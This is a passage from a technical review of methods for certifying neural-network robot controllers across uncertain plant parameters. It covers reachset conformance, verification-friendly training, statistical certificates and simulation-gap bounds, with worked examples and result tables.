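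where w covers whatever the nominal value b = 1 gets wrong. If the real b may be anywhere from 0.85 to 1.15 and test commands stay between −1 and 1, the recordings will show values of w up to 0.15. With k = 1.1, the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.1 x(t) + w(t), and the state settles within 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, of zero. A proof over the interval for b would have shown convergence all the way to zero. Treating a constant error as a disturbance has weakened the result.

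In return, w also covers effects that have no parameter in the equations. Suppose the machine has b = 1 but each command takes effect one step late. When the command switches from 1 to −1, w reaches 2. The computed band then extends 2.2 either side of zero, which would require commands far larger than those tested. The proof therefore fails, which is the correct result because this delay makes the loop unstable.

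Lützow and colleagues also distinguish reachset conformance from the stricter trace conformance, in which the model must reproduce each recorded sequence as a whole. In their pendulum example, a single disturbance moves a resting pendulum to angle a or −a, where it stays for the next step. The reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps, so the sets alone would allow a jump from a to −a, which never occurs in any run. Safety proofs need only the reachable sets, but training uses whole episodes, so trace conformance is better for a model meant for both.

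Sampling from a conformant set is simple if the set is a box. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, identify such boxes and draw disturbances from them in simulation to decide whether reinforcement learning is worth trying. They compare a model-based controller that ignores the disturbances with one that knows them in advance. On a chemical reactor with inaccurate reaction rates, advance knowledge lowered the cost by only 0.3% on average, so the width of the range for those rates would hardly matter for performance. On a cart-pole with an unmodelled force from the track, it lowered the cost by 98%, and reinforcement learning beat the model-based controller in all five training runs. Reinforcement learning never beat that controller when the disturbance was pure noise, even though advance knowledge would have lowered the cost by 88%.

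Some training episodes should use disturbances that persist across steps, instead of drawing new ones at each step. Over 100 steps, the average of independent uniform draws from [−0.15, 0.15] is typically within 0.01 of zero, so such draws do not reproduce the effect of a weak actuator, which falls short in the same way every time.

Identification is also slow for larger systems. On a chain of masses and springs, identification by Schulte and colleagues took about two minutes with two outputs and 73 minutes with eight, and did not finish within two hours with ten. Engineers can limit this time by identifying parts of a machine separately, since conformant models of the parts can be combined into a conformant model of the whole. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does this.

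The smallest conformant set is not always the best for control, because a small model error can do more harm than a large one. Liu and colleagues therefore optimise the uncertainty sets and the controller together, using the reachable sets of the closed loop. Their robot controllers have guaranteed limits on tracking error but are linear feedback laws, not neural networks.

### Training the controller so that proofs succeed

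A controller may work throughout the measured set and still be too hard to verify. Training can make verification easier by penalising the size of the sets a verifier will later compute.

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) replace each state the network reads during training with a small box around it. They compute a set that contains every command the network could issue for states in the box, and send the command at the centre of that set to the simulator. The training objective rewards a high return and penalises the logarithm of the set's width.

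On a navigation task, this made verification much faster, and two tools that could not verify the standard controller succeeded with the new one:

| Verification tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4 s |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 s |

Across their tasks, Wendl and colleagues could verify controllers for errors in the observed state up to nine times as large as with standard training. They also tried three methods that train against individual bad inputs. These methods helped against the kind of attack used in training but did not improve the proved worst-case return, so doing well against an adversary in training does not make a controller easier to certify.

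This method's sets represent errors in the controller's readings, and a penalty on them can be unhelpful when the plant itself is uncertain. With u = −kx, a reading error of size e changes the command by ke, so the penalty favours a small gain. Lowering k from 1.1 to 0.8 would raise the lower edge of the robust set from 0.182 to 0.25, excluding the weakest actuators. Wendl and colleagues saw similarly conservative control in practice, where their most robust quadrotor controller took longer to reach its goal.

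Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, penalise the reachable states of the whole closed loop instead. Their tool, DiffReach, combines Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds and is differentiable, which means that it can calculate how each network weight affects the size of the reachable set. Training then minimises

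tracking error + λ × log(1 + total width of the reachable sets),

where the total runs over all steps and state variables, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training starts with short runs and large initial uncertainty, then lengthens the runs and reduces the uncertainty to the intended level.

In the worked example, this kind of penalty does what a designer would want. If b is treated as an extra state with values in [0.2, 1.95], the width after one step is proportional to the largest absolute value of the factor 1.2 − bk over that range. The gain that minimises it is about 1.116, which gives the factor the same absolute value, 0.977, at both ends of the range. Penalising the reachable set is then the same as max-min training on the growth of the state, and the minimised value also proves stability because it is below 1.

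Shen and Chou vary initial states in their training experiments, not plant parameters. However, DiffReach already treats the command as an extra state that stays constant within a control period, and a constant mass could enter the equations the same way.

On a quadrotor and on a task of pushing a T-shaped object, the penalty made the reachable sets much tighter and only slightly worsened tracking or prediction. In a separate test, the tool bounded the motion of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 states in total, over 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. Long runs remain difficult. When the test runs of the quadrotor controller were five times as long, 42% of them ended with infinitely large computed sets. Splitting the initial angles into eight cells reduced this to 24%.

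In the pushing task, the plant model is a neural network trained on data, so the guarantee applies to that network and not to the real contact between pusher and object. Shen and Chou list contact-rich plants among the open problems, and training ranges of friction matter most for these plants.

### Accepting a statistical certificate

If no proof is within reach, a designer can use the same loop of training and checking with random tests in place of the proof. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, do this for a set of initial states, which they enlarge as the controller improves:

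1. Design a linear controller on a linear model of the plant, and compute an ellipsoid of initial states that it provably keeps safe.
2. Choose representative initial states from the ellipsoid, give each a random sequence of disturbances, and train a neural network on these scenarios.
3. Test the network on newly drawn scenarios. If any fail, add them to the training scenarios, retrain, and repeat the test with new draws.
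4. Once the network passes, lengthen the ellipsoid along one axis and return to step 2.
5. If no network passes on a longer axis, restore the last version that passed, lock that axis and try the next. Stop when all axes are locked.

The training method is an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that score better. A pass means, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios fail. This requires 459 draws, according to the formula for tests without a failure.

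The final region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor. If these are ratios of volume, as the aim of maximising volume implies, both correspond to axes about 57% longer on average, because the cart-pole has four states and the quadrotor has 12. The smaller, certified regions belong to a different controller, the linear one from step 1, and come with a proof for the linear model.

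Curcio and colleagues compared their networks with four controllers trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All four were trained with domain randomization. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each controller broke a safety limit.

| Controller | Cart-pole, initial region | Cart-pole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
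|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curcio and colleagues, with or without noise in training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with a reward for stability | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with safety constraints | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC as a correction to the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

Domain randomization alone was thus far from enough to pass the test. But the winning method also used far more computing, about 2,460 core-hours for the cart-pole network and about 14,330 for the quadrotor one, compared with roughly 4 and 10 for the SAC controllers.

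Curcio and colleagues tested only their own networks and the linear controller on hardware. They released a real cart-pole from three positions, with and without a strong fan blowing on it. The network trained with noise in its readings and commands settled within two seconds every time. The network trained without noise took 14 to 20 seconds, as did the linear controller in all but one case. Both networks had passed the test on the enlarged region, so the training noise must explain most of the difference in speed. On a real quadrotor, both networks completed a course of waypoints in front of the fan, while the linear controller failed.

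The researchers conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to hardware, because networks saved after the first stage did worse. The one trained without noise could not stabilise the cart-pole, and neither first-stage quadrotor network finished the course in a detailed simulator. But later networks had also trained for longer, so the size of the region may not be the cause. The SAC controllers never flew, so the experiments do not show whether failing the test predicts failure on hardware.

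This region is a set of initial states under disturbances, not plant parameters, so it does not certify an interval for mass or friction. The loop could be adapted to draw a mass with each initial state and widen the mass range whenever the controller passes. The training and tested ranges would then be identical. This would still be a weaker kind of guarantee than a proof, since 1% of the draws may fail and all the failures may lie at the same end of the range.

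The stated confidence also applies to a single test, but the loop tests many controllers. Dividing the 1% allowance for a wrong pass among 20 tests would correct for this and raise the draws per test from 459 to 757.

### Bounding the gap between equations and simulator

The methods so far leave open whether the equations in a proof agree with the simulator used for training. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure this difference and treat it as a disturbance:

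1. Choose sample states so that every possible state is close to one of them, and a finite set of commands.
2. For each state and command, compute the next state from the equations and run the simulator many times for one step.
3. Fit a function γ that is at least as large as every observed difference between the equations' result and the simulator's average result.
4. Add an allowance for states between the samples and for the error in the average.
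5. Design a controller for the equations that tolerates an error of up to γ at each step.

A proof for the equations plus this error then also gives some guarantee about the simulator, including effects such as contact that the equations omit. The bound does not cover the real machine. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap on real data to future work.

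In Gazebo simulations of a wheeled TurtleBot, a controller based on an earlier version of the method, which ignored randomness in the simulator, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The theorem is weaker than this test result because it covers only the average trajectory, which can pass safely between obstacles while individual runs hit them. Its stated probability of 95.95% also comes from an inequality applied to one state and command at a time, so it does not cover all states and commands together.

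The published gap, γ, is puzzlingly large. It is about 0.11 m per step for each position coordinate, but the robot covers only 0.01 m per step at full speed. The paper's formula and constants give about 0.02 m, which is still twice as far as the robot can move in a step. No controller could hold the robot's position against an error that large in the worst direction at every step, so the figures do not explain why the design succeeded. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours for this three-state robot, and the number of samples rises steeply with each additional state.

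### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Guarantee | Knowledge of the plant | Systems shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples returned to training | Proof for every value in the cells that pass | Equations and a measured interval | Pendulum with two states and an uncertain torque factor |
| Conformant uncertainty sets | Proof for the model, and a statistical bound on new behaviour | Nominal equations and recordings of the machine | Data from an industrial robot |
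| Training for verifiability | None from training alone; a proof if verification then succeeds | Equations or a learned model | Quadrotor with 12 states; reachable sets alone for 72 states |
| Statistical certificate | At most 1% of draws fail, with 99% confidence per test | A simulator, and a linear model for the first region | Quadrotor with 12 states |
| Simulation-gap function | Statistical bound on average behaviour in the simulator | Equations and a simulator | Wheeled robot with three states |

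Only the pendulum in the first row has a certified interval for a physical quantity of the plant. The results for the larger systems cover uncertainty in initial states or readings, or give a weaker guarantee. The methods can still be combined. Conformance can supply the measured set, a penalty on reachable sets can make the proof easier, and counterexamples can guide the retraining.

### Should the ranges be equal?

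For safety, the certified interval must contain the parameter values the machine may have. The training range affects safety only through the controller it produces, so the two ranges don't need the same end points.

Proofs usually fail near the edge of the robust set, so that set has to extend beyond the interval that the designer wants to certify. Training on values outside the interval is a simple way to encourage this. It can also protect against unmodelled effects, as the wide margins for Gräfe and colleagues' quadrotor may have done, whereas a proof covers only the effects included in its equations or in a disturbance bound.

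Widening the training range can reduce precision or add plants that no controller can handle. Less obviously, it can lead to a controller that fails on part of the measured set, even when the range includes the whole set. In the worked example, the gain that fails on the smallest share of [0.1, 1.9] is about 1.16, but certifying [0.15, 1.5] requires a gain between 1.33 and 1.47.

The certified range can sometimes be wider than the training range. Wendl and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated quadrotor with sensor errors of up to 0.1 and could still verify its stability with errors of 0.15. Their result concerns sensor errors, but the gain of 1.1 in the worked example also works for actuators stronger than any in training.

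A designer can use the certificate to choose the width of the training range. Starting from the measured set, the designer widens the range in steps and tries to certify each new controller on the measured set. When the proof fails and simulation finds real counterexamples, the range has become too wide. Each step requires a training run and a proof, but the stopping point depends on the values the machine may have. By contrast, a controller can meet the 50% success threshold of Tiboni and colleagues and still fail at those values.
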